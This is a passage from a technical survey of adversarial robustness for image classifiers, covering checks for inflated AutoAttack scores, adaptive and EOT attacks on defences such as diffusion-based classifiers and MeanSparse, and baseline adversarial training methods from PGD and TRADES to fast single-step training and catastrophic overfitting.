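A third check is to raise ε until the attack has to succeed. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives that grey image a single label, so only images of that class can count as robust, and robust accuracy cannot exceed 10% on CIFAR-10 or about 0.1% on ImageNet. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.

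Well before that point, accuracy should fall steadily. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, ran AutoAttack at several bounds on a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, that they had trained at 4/255:

| ε | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 66.9% | 56.1% | 43.8% | 30.4% |

Each extra 2/255 of perturbation lowers accuracy by a little more than the one before, from 9.0 points for the first increase to 13.4 for the final one. An accuracy curve that flattens out far above chance would be suspicious.

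The AutoAttack software makes some checks of its own. It prints a warning in these cases, among others:

- The model gives different outputs when it classifies the same images twice, which means that it is random.
- The outputs are probabilities instead of raw class scores. Converting scores to probabilities can make the gradients vanish.
- The gradient is exactly zero for some images.
- The model computes gradients while it classifies, which suggests an optimisation loop.
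- Square lowers the robust accuracy that the other three attacks left.

The software still prints a score after a warning, so someone who copies only the final number can miss the problem. Any report of robust accuracy should state whether a warning appeared.

These checks can show that a score is inflated, but a model may pass all of them and still have adversarial images that no standard attack finds.

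### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Suppose a model rounds every pixel value to one of ten levels before classifying the image. The gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient attack fails. But because rounding changes each value only slightly, the tester can keep it when running the model and leave it out when computing the gradient. This gives roughly the gradient of the network behind the rounding step, and the attack works again. If a model instead has a detector that rejects suspicious images, the attack's loss has to include the detector.

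Designing a good adaptive attack is hard. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and got around all of them, although the original papers already included adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, which is the main reason a fixed set of attacks like AutoAttack cannot replace an adaptive evaluation.

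AutoAttack is probably enough for an ordinary adversarially trained network with no added defense, since MultiTargeted barely lowered the scores of three top CIFAR-10 entries. If a model has an extra component meant to stop attacks, the evaluation needs to include an attack on that component, and a score from AutoAttack alone is less trustworthy. The maintainers of RobustBench accept stronger attacks and adaptive evaluations as additions to their standard test.

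### Random noise: from 46.0% to 17.3%

Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, looked for a way to get robustness without the cost of adversarial training. They started from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by learning to remove noise from them. To classify an image $x$, they first add random noise $n$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n,\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

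The timestep $t$ sets the amount of noise, because $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows. The noisy image goes through a frozen diffusion model, and a small classifier takes features from one of the model's blocks as input. Only this classifier needs training, so the method takes very little compute to train.

One version, with an attention layer as the classifier and $t=50$, had 46.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The other results for the same model already gave reasons for doubt:

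| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 81.00% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 80.96% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 34.05% |
| APGD | 33.40% |
| AutoAttack | 46.00% |

APGD is part of AutoAttack, so on a deterministic model and the same images, accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be higher than under APGD alone. Here it is 12.6 points higher, and the two other attention versions that Yagoda and colleagues tested show almost the same gap. The PGD results are also odd, since ten steps barely reduced accuracy and twenty steps removed more than half of it. All the AutoAttack scores are whole percentages, which would fit a test on only 100 images. If so, the 95% interval around 46% is about ±10 points.

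Randomness causes trouble for a gradient attack because each step sees only one draw of the noise. The gradient from that draw is partly a response to the noise, and the next draw may point elsewhere. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with this by attacking the average loss over the noise $r$. At each step the attacker draws the noise $K$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_r\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y;r)\big]\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y;r_k)$$

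Suppose the true gradient for one pixel value is 0.1 and the noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. With one draw, the sign is right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging 20 draws reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.067, and the sign is right about 93% of the time. This takes 20 times the compute, so a 100-step APGD run needs 4,000 passes per image instead of 200. AutoAttack has a separate version for random models that does this averaging.

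In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) used EOT to reduce the 46.0% to 17.3%. They call the evaluation simple and don't give the number of draws, so an attacker may be able to get below 17.3%. Averaging may not explain the whole 28.7-point drop, since APGD had already reached 33.4% without it.

Huang and colleagues also removed the randomness by fixing the noise, then trained a linear classifier on the features of another diffusion model and attacked it on CIFAR-10. The classifier resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but clearly worse than an adversarially trained one. Diffusion features seem to give some real robustness, though much less than the first score suggested. When Huang and colleagues adversarially trained the diffusion network itself, it reached 55.76%, close to the 55.27% of a standard adversarially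 trained WideResNet.

Random noise can also make a score too low. Suppose a model labels an unmodified image correctly on 99% of random draws of the noise. An attack that queries the model up to 1,000 times and stops at the first error will almost certainly encounter one, even if it never changes a pixel. A tester should therefore choose the altered image first, then classify it again with many fresh draws and report the average accuracy.

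On ImageNet, Yagoda and colleagues reported 46.3% with a linear classifier and 39.0% with an attention layer. Both figures come from ten-step PGD, the kind of test that barely affected the CIFAR-10 models, so they can't be compared with the AutoAttack scores on the ImageNet leaderboard.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a harder case because it is deterministic and its scores are at the top of the leaderboard. It modifies a network after adversarial training has finished. Inside the network, each feature has an average value μ. MeanSparse adds an operator at the activation functions that removes small deviations from this average. In its simplest form, with a threshold τ, the operator is

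$$h'=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |h-\mu|\le\tau\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to classification, but an attacker can combine many of them to change the label. Removing them should reduce clean accuracy only slightly while taking away part of what the attack relies on.

Amini and colleagues reported that MeanSparse raised the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.07% to 72.08%. On ImageNet, the accuracy rose from 59.56% to 59.64%, a difference of four images out of 5,000. RobustBench now lists a MeanSparse model at 75.28% on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported 73.71% for their best model, 1.6 points lower, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

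The same operator can also mask gradients. Inside the threshold its output is constant, so the derivative is zero and the attack gets no signal from that feature. At the edge of the threshold the output jumps by τ, which an attacker could use, but the gradient does not reflect the jump. Some of the gain may therefore be real, because the operator does erase small changes, and some may come from weaker attacks.

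The leaderboard entry doesn't settle this, because it also comes from AutoAttack, and three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients. Two other tests would be more informative. One is to run the model with the operator but skip it when computing gradients, as in the rounding example. The other is to attack the original network, which lacks the operator, and try the resulting images on the modified one. These images should transfer well because both networks share the same trained weights. If neither test lowers the score, the CIFAR-10 gain is much more credible. Until then, it is reasonable to treat the gain as provisional and report accuracy both with and without the operator. The ImageNet gain is too small to matter whatever the tests show.

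### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

Even with a perfect attack, it would be unclear what the score means, because robust accuracy assumes that the correct label stays the same for every permitted change. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 can alter an image so much that a person would no longer choose the original label.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with their best model, which AutoAttack fooled on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence in each label as high or low. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did the same. The three people then labelled the original versions.

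Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network because the attack had made the image look like another class, and the rest were ambiguous.

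They also estimated that people would average 90.46% accuracy on the whole attacked test set, assuming they would label the other 7,371 images correctly. This works out to about 1,675 correct answers on the 2,629 images, or 64%. GPT-4 got 44% of those images right, which gives 85.31% overall. The overall human figure agrees with the limit near 90% that the same paper predicts from its compute experiments.

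The agreement is striking, but the human estimate is rough because it relies on a very small sample of three raters from one research team. Nobody labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, and people would surely miss a few of them, so leaving them out makes 90.46% too high. The attack also targeted the network, and people might do worse against changes designed to fool people.

The attack did not cause all of the human errors. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so their accuracy on the originals was roughly 85% to 89%. Each rater made about 950 errors on the attacked images and would probably have made 300 to 400 of them without the attack. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and these 2,629 were presumably among the harder ones.

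Removing the 727 invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The adjusted score isn't suitable for ranking models. This network misclassified all 727 images, so removing them can only raise its accuracy. AutoAttack would produce different altered images for a different network, and someone would have to label those too.

This study gives no comparable figure for ImageNet. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which small ℓ2 changes to high-resolution ImageNet pictures fooled people, especially when the changes came from attacking a robust network. They say the effect on other benchmarks needs further study. The CIFAR-10 share of 7% can't be assumed to hold for ImageNet, which has half the perturbation bound, far larger images and many classes that people find hard to tell apart even without an attack.

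### Robust models and human judgement

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a high robust accuracy indicates that a model divides images into classes much as people do. They used four ImageNet models, all adversarially trained at 4/255, with AutoAttack accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3%.

They searched for images on which two of the models confidently disagreed. An image generator produced candidates, and a search algorithm adjusted the generator's input until one model was confident of class A and the other of class B. The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. They collected 1,008 images using six pairs of models and eight classes, such as lion, golden retriever and race car. Ten people from a group of sixty then chose between the two classes for each image.

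Each model agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

The four models average 50% because of the design. When two models always disagree on a two-way choice, their rates of agreement with people must add up to 100%. It is informative, however, that no model stood out. If one had shared people's class boundaries, it could have scored around 86% while the others scored much lower.

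Seventeen other RobustBench models that were not used to make the images give a fairer measure of the general gap between models and people. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. More robust models did not agree with people significantly more often.

These results are compatible with the models' robust accuracies, because robust accuracy measures performance only within a small distance of real photographs, and the generated images lie outside that region. Reznik and colleagues also picked the images that robust models disagreed on most, so agreement on ordinary photographs would be higher. Their finding is still a good reason not to present robust accuracy as evidence of human-like vision.

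### Other norms and random changes

A model trained against ℓ∞ attacks may be much weaker against other kinds of small changes. Singh and colleagues trained ImageNet models at 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and ran AutoAttack in two norms that the training had not used. The ℓ2 bound was 2.0, which is about 1.3/255 per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly across the image. The ℓ1 bound was 75, enough to change 75 of the 150,528 values from black to full brightness.

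| Model | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2.0 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from earlier work | 33.2% | 18.9% | 3.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

The differences between rows are more useful than those between columns, which are not directly comparable because the three bounds are separate choices. The two ConvNeXt-T models differ only in their first layers: one cuts the image into separate patches, and the other processes it with overlapping convolutions. Their ℓ∞ scores are less than a point apart, but the one with overlapping convolutions is about ten points better in both other norms. ViT-B, a vision transformer, is 1.5 points behind ConvNeXt-B in the ℓ∞ norm but 7.2 points ahead in the ℓ2 norm.

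Robust accuracy can rise in one norm while falling in another. When Huang and colleagues added generated images to the training data of an ImageNet ViT-B, its ℓ∞ accuracy rose from 51.6% to 54.9%, but its ℓ2 accuracy fell from 53.3% to 50.8%. The ℓ2 results varied by about a point between training runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Anyone who expects attacks outside the ℓ∞ norm should also measure accuracy in other norms, preferably including an ensemble of minimum-norm attacks for ℓ2.

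Robust accuracy also ignores how common the harmful changes are. If one permitted change in a billion fools the model, the image counts as broken, even though random noise would almost never produce that change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measure the complementary quantity, the probability that the label stays correct under a random change:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

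The tester has to choose the distribution of δ, for example uniform noise within the perturbation bound. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods on 229 models. In most cases, adversarial training raised this probability more than methods designed to raise it, and it also improved worst-case robustness. The specialised methods had higher clean accuracy but lower worst-case robustness. They may be the better choice for a product that faces sensor noise but no attacker. The largest datasets were Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-50, a reduced version of ImageNet, so it is unclear whether the same trade-off holds with all 1,000 classes.

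## Choosing baseline training methods

Anyone who proposes a new training method has to show that it beats an existing one, called the baseline. For a given attack, the size of the gain depends as much on the baseline as on the new method. If researchers train the baseline badly, almost any alternative will look like an improvement.

Many comparisons use PGD adversarial training, TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation as baselines. Researchers who lacked the compute to run these on ImageNet turned to free and single-step adversarial training, which need far fewer passes through the network. Two kinds of overfitting can ruin a baseline without showing up in the training loss or the clean accuracy.

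### PGD adversarial training

PGD adversarial training attacks each batch from a random start, then updates the weights with the cross-entropy loss on the attacked images alone. Later CIFAR work often uses ten attack steps instead of the original seven. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start on the next pass through the training set.

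The recipe was meant to improve on training with FGSM, the one-step attack. At large ε, FGSM produces such a narrow set of images that the network overfits to them and has no robustness to PGD. At small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find nearly the same images, in which case FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on.

Network size matters too. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. If a PGD baseline stays at chance accuracy, the first thing to try is a larger network.

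A comparison with PGD adversarial training shows whether a new method does better than training on strongly attacked images. One of the baseline's few settings is the ε used in training. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, trained CIFAR networks with ε from 1/255 to 8/255 in steps of 1/255. Smaller values gave higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. So if a new method has higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than the baseline, training the baseline with a smaller ε might give the same result.

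Balaji and colleagues argue that no single ε suits every image. Some CIFAR-10 images lie within 8/255 of an image from another class, while others could tolerate a larger change. Their method gives each training image its own ε, which grows when the attack fails and shrinks when it succeeds. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.20% to 87.26%, and accuracy under 1,000-step PGD fell from 42.36% to 41.16%.

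Their ImageNet baseline, typical of PGD training at the time, used 30 attack steps at 16/255 and ran on 64 or 128 GPUs. The resulting ResNet-50 had 50.99% clean accuracy, compared with 75.80% after ordinary training, and 35.82% accuracy at 16/255. The 35.82% isn't comparable to an AutoAttack score because the test attack targeted one randomly chosen wrong class per image, which is much easier to resist than an attack that can target any of the 999 wrong classes. At 4/255, the test attack lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

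### TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, set out to control the loss of clean accuracy. They split the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unmodified images that the model mislabels. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly when unmodified but mislabels under attack, which equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. The ConvNeXt that Singh and colleagues tested at several bounds had 75.9% clean accuracy and 56.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. Its natural error was therefore 24.1% and its boundary error 19.8%, which add up to a robust error of 43.9%.

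PGD adversarial training lowers the total without separating the parts. TRADES has one term for each:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TRADES}}=\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the model gives to image $x$. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they differ more. This term doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises only predictions that change under attack. A larger β gives stability more weight relative to clean accuracy.

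The toy example shows why β is usually well above 1. The attack at 8/255 changes the probabilities for cat, dog and truck from (0.48, 0.40, 0.12) to (0.41, 0.46, 0.13). The cross-entropy on the original image is 0.73, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01, even though the predicted label changes from cat to dog. Even with β = 10, the penalty adds only about 0.1 to the loss.

To find $\delta$, the trainer runs PGD on the KL term instead of the cross-entropy. The attack has to start from a random point because the divergence is at its minimum at $\delta=0$, so its gradient there is zero and PGD would leave $\delta$ unchanged. Huang, Chen and Lin use ten attack steps and β = 5 on CIFAR, and three steps and β = 10 on ImageNet.

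The order of the arguments to the KL divergence is easy to get wrong when reimplementing TRADES. The public TRADES code puts the clean probabilities first, as above, but *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the loss with the probabilities for the attacked images first. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so these are different losses, and a paper should state which one it used.

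A comparison against TRADES should cover several values of β. Suppose a new loss gives two points more clean accuracy and one point less robust accuracy than TRADES at β = 5. TRADES at β = 3 might give the same result. The improvement is much more convincing if the new method is better on both measures, or lies above the whole curve that TRADES traces as β varies.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes cases where a TRADES model looks more robust than it is, so the short PGD test used to monitor training may not be enough.

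### Robust overfitting

Extra epochs can do more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training, where a few more rarely reduce test accuracy by much. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls for the rest of training. They called this robust overfitting and observed it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

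They also found that stopping PGD adversarial training near its peak matched the gains of almost all the newer methods of the time, including TRADES. This is a serious problem for published comparisons, because testing every model at the last epoch can make a new method that only slows the decline after the peak look several points better than a baseline that was just as good fifty epochs earlier.

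Robust accuracy on images that the model doesn't train on is the only reliable sign of the problem, because the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays about the same. A trainer can set aside a thousand or more training images, attack them with ten-step PGD after each epoch, and save the weights whenever their robust accuracy improves. Choosing the checkpoint on test images would make the final score slightly too high. This mistake is easy to make on ImageNet, where the official validation set serves as the test set.

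Early stopping is the simplest remedy for overfitting. Another is to keep a running average of the weights and test that average. Huang, Chen and Lin do this in their CIFAR runs, where each update keeps 99.5% of the old average and adds 0.5% of the current weights. More training data also helps, and Huang, Chen and Lin describe adversarial training on diffusion-generated images as arguably the most effective approach so far. Reporting both the best and the last checkpoint shows how much overfitting remains.

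### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, deals with robust overfitting by attacking the weights as well as the images. Wu, Xia and Wang introduced it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). The idea is that a model generalises better if small changes to its weights don't raise the loss much. The objective adds a second maximization to adversarial training:

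$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l$$

The change $v$ to the weights applies to the whole batch, while each image has its own $\delta$. The constraint is relative because layers differ in scale. With a typical γ of 0.005 to 0.01, the change to a layer is at most 1% of the size of its weights. A training step goes as follows:

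1. Attack the images with PGD at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss on those images.
3. Compute the weight gradient at this worse point.
4. Restore the original weights and apply the gradient to them.

Steps 2 and 3 add one forward and backward pass to ordinary adversarial training, which is little compared with a ten-step attack. AWP works with either the cross-entropy loss or TRADES, so it makes more sense as an addition to a baseline than as an alternative to one.

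*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) examines why adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) improves robustness. Most of the gain comes from suppressing robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations somewhat raise the best robust accuracy reached during training, but large ones lower it significantly, presumably because the network uses capacity to resist weight changes that no attacker will make.

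Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is the right comparison for any new regulariser. If a method beats plain PGD training at the last epoch but doesn't improve robustness when combined with AWP, it is probably just another way to limit robust overfitting.

### Free adversarial training

Training with a ten-step PGD attack takes ten forward and backward passes before each weight update. *Adversarial training for free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) points out that much of this work is wasted. A backward pass can compute gradients for both the weights and the pixels, but PGD training uses only the pixel gradient during the attack and only the weight gradient afterwards.

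Free adversarial training uses both. It repeats each batch $m$ times in a row, and each repeat makes these two updates from a single backward pass:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi\big(\delta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y))\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate and $\Pi$ clips each value of δ to [−ε, ε]. The perturbation carries over from one repeat to the next, so it builds up over $m$ steps like a PGD attack. Dividing the number of epochs by $m$ keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training.

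The approach has two weaknesses. The network trains on the same images $m$ times in a row, which makes the updates less varied, so $m$ can't be very large. The pixel gradient also comes from the weights before the update, so every perturbation is slightly out of date when the network trains on it.

Free training was once the known method that needed the least compute, so comparing a new method with it showed whether the new method achieved more robust accuracy for the compute it used. Free training is no longer a strong baseline, because single-step methods usually reach higher robust accuracy in the same training time.

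### Single-step training with a random start

Mądry and colleagues had dismissed FGSM training at large ε. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that it can work if the attack starts from a random point:

$$\delta_0\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)^d,\qquad \delta=\Pi\big(\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_0,y))\big),\qquad \alpha=1.25\,\varepsilon$$

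Training then updates the weights once on $x+\delta$. Each batch needs two forward-backward passes, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. The method appears in papers as FGSM-RS, Fast AT or R-FGSM.

The step size matters because a larger step removes more of the variety that the random start adds to the training examples. Measured in the direction of the attack's step, the change to one pixel value starts uniformly at random between −ε and ε. A step of 1.25ε takes it to the edge of the permitted range if it started above −0.25ε, which happens 62.5% of the time. Otherwise, it ends between 0.25ε and ε. With a step of 1.75ε, 87.5% of the values end at the edge. With a step of 2ε they all do, and the random start affects only where the attacker measures the gradient.

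A larger step makes the attack stronger, which should make the network more robust. But the network then trains almost entirely on images at the corners of the permitted region, which can make training fail badly.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the single-step method at ε = 8/255. Training went well with a step size of 10/255 (1.25ε), but at 14/255 (1.75ε) it led to catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to almost zero.

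The network has learned to resist one particular attack. After the collapse, the loss is low at the corners, where the training images lie, and highest partway between the original image and a corner. A single large step jumps over this high-loss area, but PGD finds it by taking smaller steps.

The risk grows with both ε and network size. The table shows AutoAttack results from the same paper for single-step training on CIFAR-10, with the step at 1.25ε:

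| Network | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 42.95% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Some training images are more likely than others to make a network collapse. Huang, Fan and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 images by the average size of their pixel gradients, then trained separate networks on the 20%, 30% or 40% with the smallest gradients and on the same shares with the largest. The networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed at smaller step sizes. The loss on these images changes quickly as the pixels change, so a single gradient poorly predicts the loss a full step away.

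Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the collapse to "abnormal adversarial examples", training images on which the single-step attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. In a run at 16/255, the collapse came in the ninth epoch. Lin found that a penalty that keeps these examples from forming can prevent the collapse.

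Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting leave different traces in the training logs:

| What to log | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy under the training attack | keeps rising slowly | jumps up |
| Held-out accuracy under PGD | falls by a few points over many epochs | falls to almost zero, often within one epoch |
| Held-out clean accuracy | roughly steady | stays high, and may rise |
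| Images whose loss falls under the attack | no particular sign | multiply around the collapse |

Someone who logs only single-step accuracy during training will mistake the collapse in robustness for an improvement. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch is enough to catch it. On ImageNet this takes 10,000 forward and backward passes, compared with about 2.6 million for an epoch of single-step training.

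Preventing the collapse is harder than noticing it. Stopping training just before the collapse leaves the network far from fully trained, because fast methods use short schedules. Taking two or three smaller attack steps usually works but loses some of the speed advantage. Another method, FGSM-GA, penalizes differences in direction between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random nearby point. It kept the WideResNet at 39.44% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but more than doubled the training time. On ImageNet, Huang, Fan and colleagues could not fit a ResNet-50 with this penalty into their GPU memory.

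A third method tests several points along the attack step and trains on one that already fools the network. It kept the WideResNet's robust accuracy at 38.82% on CIFAR-10 but failed on CIFAR-100, where the ResNet-18 reached 1.09% and the WideResNet 0.00%.

### Adaptive step sizes

Huang, Fan and colleagues used their finding about gradients to design adversarial training with adaptive step size, or ATAS. It keeps the single step but gives each training image its own step size, which is small for images with large gradients and large for the rest. For image $i$ in epoch $j$, with pixel gradient $g_i^j$, the step size is

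$$v_i^j=0.5\,v_i^{j-1}+0.5\,\|g_i^j\|_2^2,\qquad \alpha_i^j=\frac{16}{255}\cdot\frac{c}{c+\sqrt{v_i^j}}$$

The first formula keeps a running average of the squared gradient size, so that one unusual epoch doesn't change the step too much. The second turns this average into a step size of at most 16/255. The constant $c$ is 0.01 on CIFAR and 0.1 on ImageNet, where gradients are larger because images have more pixels. On CIFAR, an image with $\sqrt v$ = 0.01 gets a step of 8/255, and one with $\sqrt v$ = 0.03 gets 4/255. The attack already computes the gradient, so calculating the step sizes adds almost no computation.

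In a test with random starts, the adaptive steps averaged 10.8/255, and a WideResNet-28-10 trained normally, although it had collapsed with a fixed step of 8/255. But a small step can't move an image far from its random start, so the attack on that image would be weak. ATAS therefore starts each attack from the perturbation it found for the same image in the previous epoch, so that small steps can add up over several epochs. The idea of reusing perturbations comes from ATTA, an earlier method that uses a fixed step of 4/255.

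Starting from old perturbations requires storing one for every training image. On ImageNet this would take about 193 GB at one byte per pixel value. Huang, Fan and colleagues shrink each perturbation from 224×224 to 32×32 for storage and enlarge it for reuse, which reduces the total to about 4 GB.

"Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size" also proves that a method close to ATAS converges faster than its fixed-step version. The proof assumes a loss that is convex in the weights and concave in the pixels, which isn't true of neural networks, so the experiments are better evidence.

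### What the low-cost methods achieved on ImageNet

The same paper compares these methods on ImageNet. All the runs for a given network took similar amounts of time, about 104 to 120 hours on two V100 cards for a ResNet-50. Free training repeated each batch four times. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy, with clean accuracy in the last column:

| Method | Epochs | ResNet-18, 2/255 | ResNet-50, 2/255 | ResNet-18, 4/255 | ResNet-50, 4/255 | ResNet-50 clean, 4/255 |
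|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 45 | 31.8% | 40.8% | 15.9% | 22.4% | 64.3% |
| Single-step, random start | 90 | 33.3% | 43.6% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 66.8% |
| ATTA | 90 | 36.1% | 45.0% | 22.5% | 29.5% | 63.3% |
| ATAS | 90 | 37.3% | 46.0% | 24.1% | 30.1% | 65.3% |

The ResNet-50 trained with the single-step method at 4/255 has the highest clean accuracy of the four but no robustness. The same method worked at 2/255, which fits Mądry and colleagues' observation that one step is enough when ε is small. It also worked on the ResNet-18 at 4/255, so a pilot study on the smaller network would have missed the problem.

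ATAS has the best robust accuracy in every column, leading ATTA by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Huang, Fan and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread across training runs, so the smallest of these leads could be due to chance. Reusing the previous epoch's perturbation seems to account for most of the improvement over free training.

The ImageNet table has no results for PGD adversarial training, which needed more compute than was available, so it doesn't show how much robustness the faster methods give up. The same paper's CIFAR-10 results suggest that the loss depends on the network and the perturbation size. At 8/255, ATAS trailed ten-step PGD by 0.6 points on ResNet-18, in about a quarter of the training time, and by 2.6 points on WideResNet-28-10, in about a fifth. At 16/255, the gap on WideResNet-28-10 was 4.7 points.

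These ImageNet figures are now mainly of historical interest. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B is 26 points more robust at 4/255 than the best model in the table, although much of that difference comes from a newer architecture and a longer training schedule.

### Later additions: ADR and IKL

Many recent methods keep the training loop and change either the labels or the loss. Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), from Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), changes the labels. Ordinary adversarial training tells the network that an attacked cat image is 100% cat, which encourages overconfidence and robust overfitting. ADR keeps a running average of the network's weights and uses this averaged network as a teacher. The new target is a mixture of the true label and the teacher's probabilities for the unmodified image:

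$$\text{target}=\lambda\,p_{\text{teacher}}(x)+(1-\lambda)\,y$$

If the teacher gives cat 0.5, dog 0.4 and truck 0.1, then λ = 0.7 produces a target of 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07. ADR lowers λ for an image when the teacher gives a wrong class the highest probability, so that bad predictions have less influence. During training, it increases λ and sharpens the teacher's probabilities because the teacher becomes more reliable.

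Improved Kullback–Leibler loss (IKL), which Cui and colleagues introduced in *Decoupled Kullback–Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024), replaces the KL term in TRADES. Let $z$ and $p$ be the scores and probabilities for the clean image, and $z'$ and $q$ those for the attacked one. The gradients of the KL term are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j}=p_j\sum_k p_k\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big],\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j}=q_j-p_j$$

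The first is the gradient of a weighted squared error between score differences, and the second is the gradient of a cross-entropy with $p$ as the target. So the squared-error part adjusts only the clean scores, and the cross-entropy part adjusts only the attacked ones. IKL lets the squared-error part adjust both sets of scores. It also replaces the weights $p_jp_k$, which come from a single image and can be unreliable, with averages over all images of the same class.

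Huang, Chen and Lin list both methods next to an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, after 200 epochs and without synthetic data:

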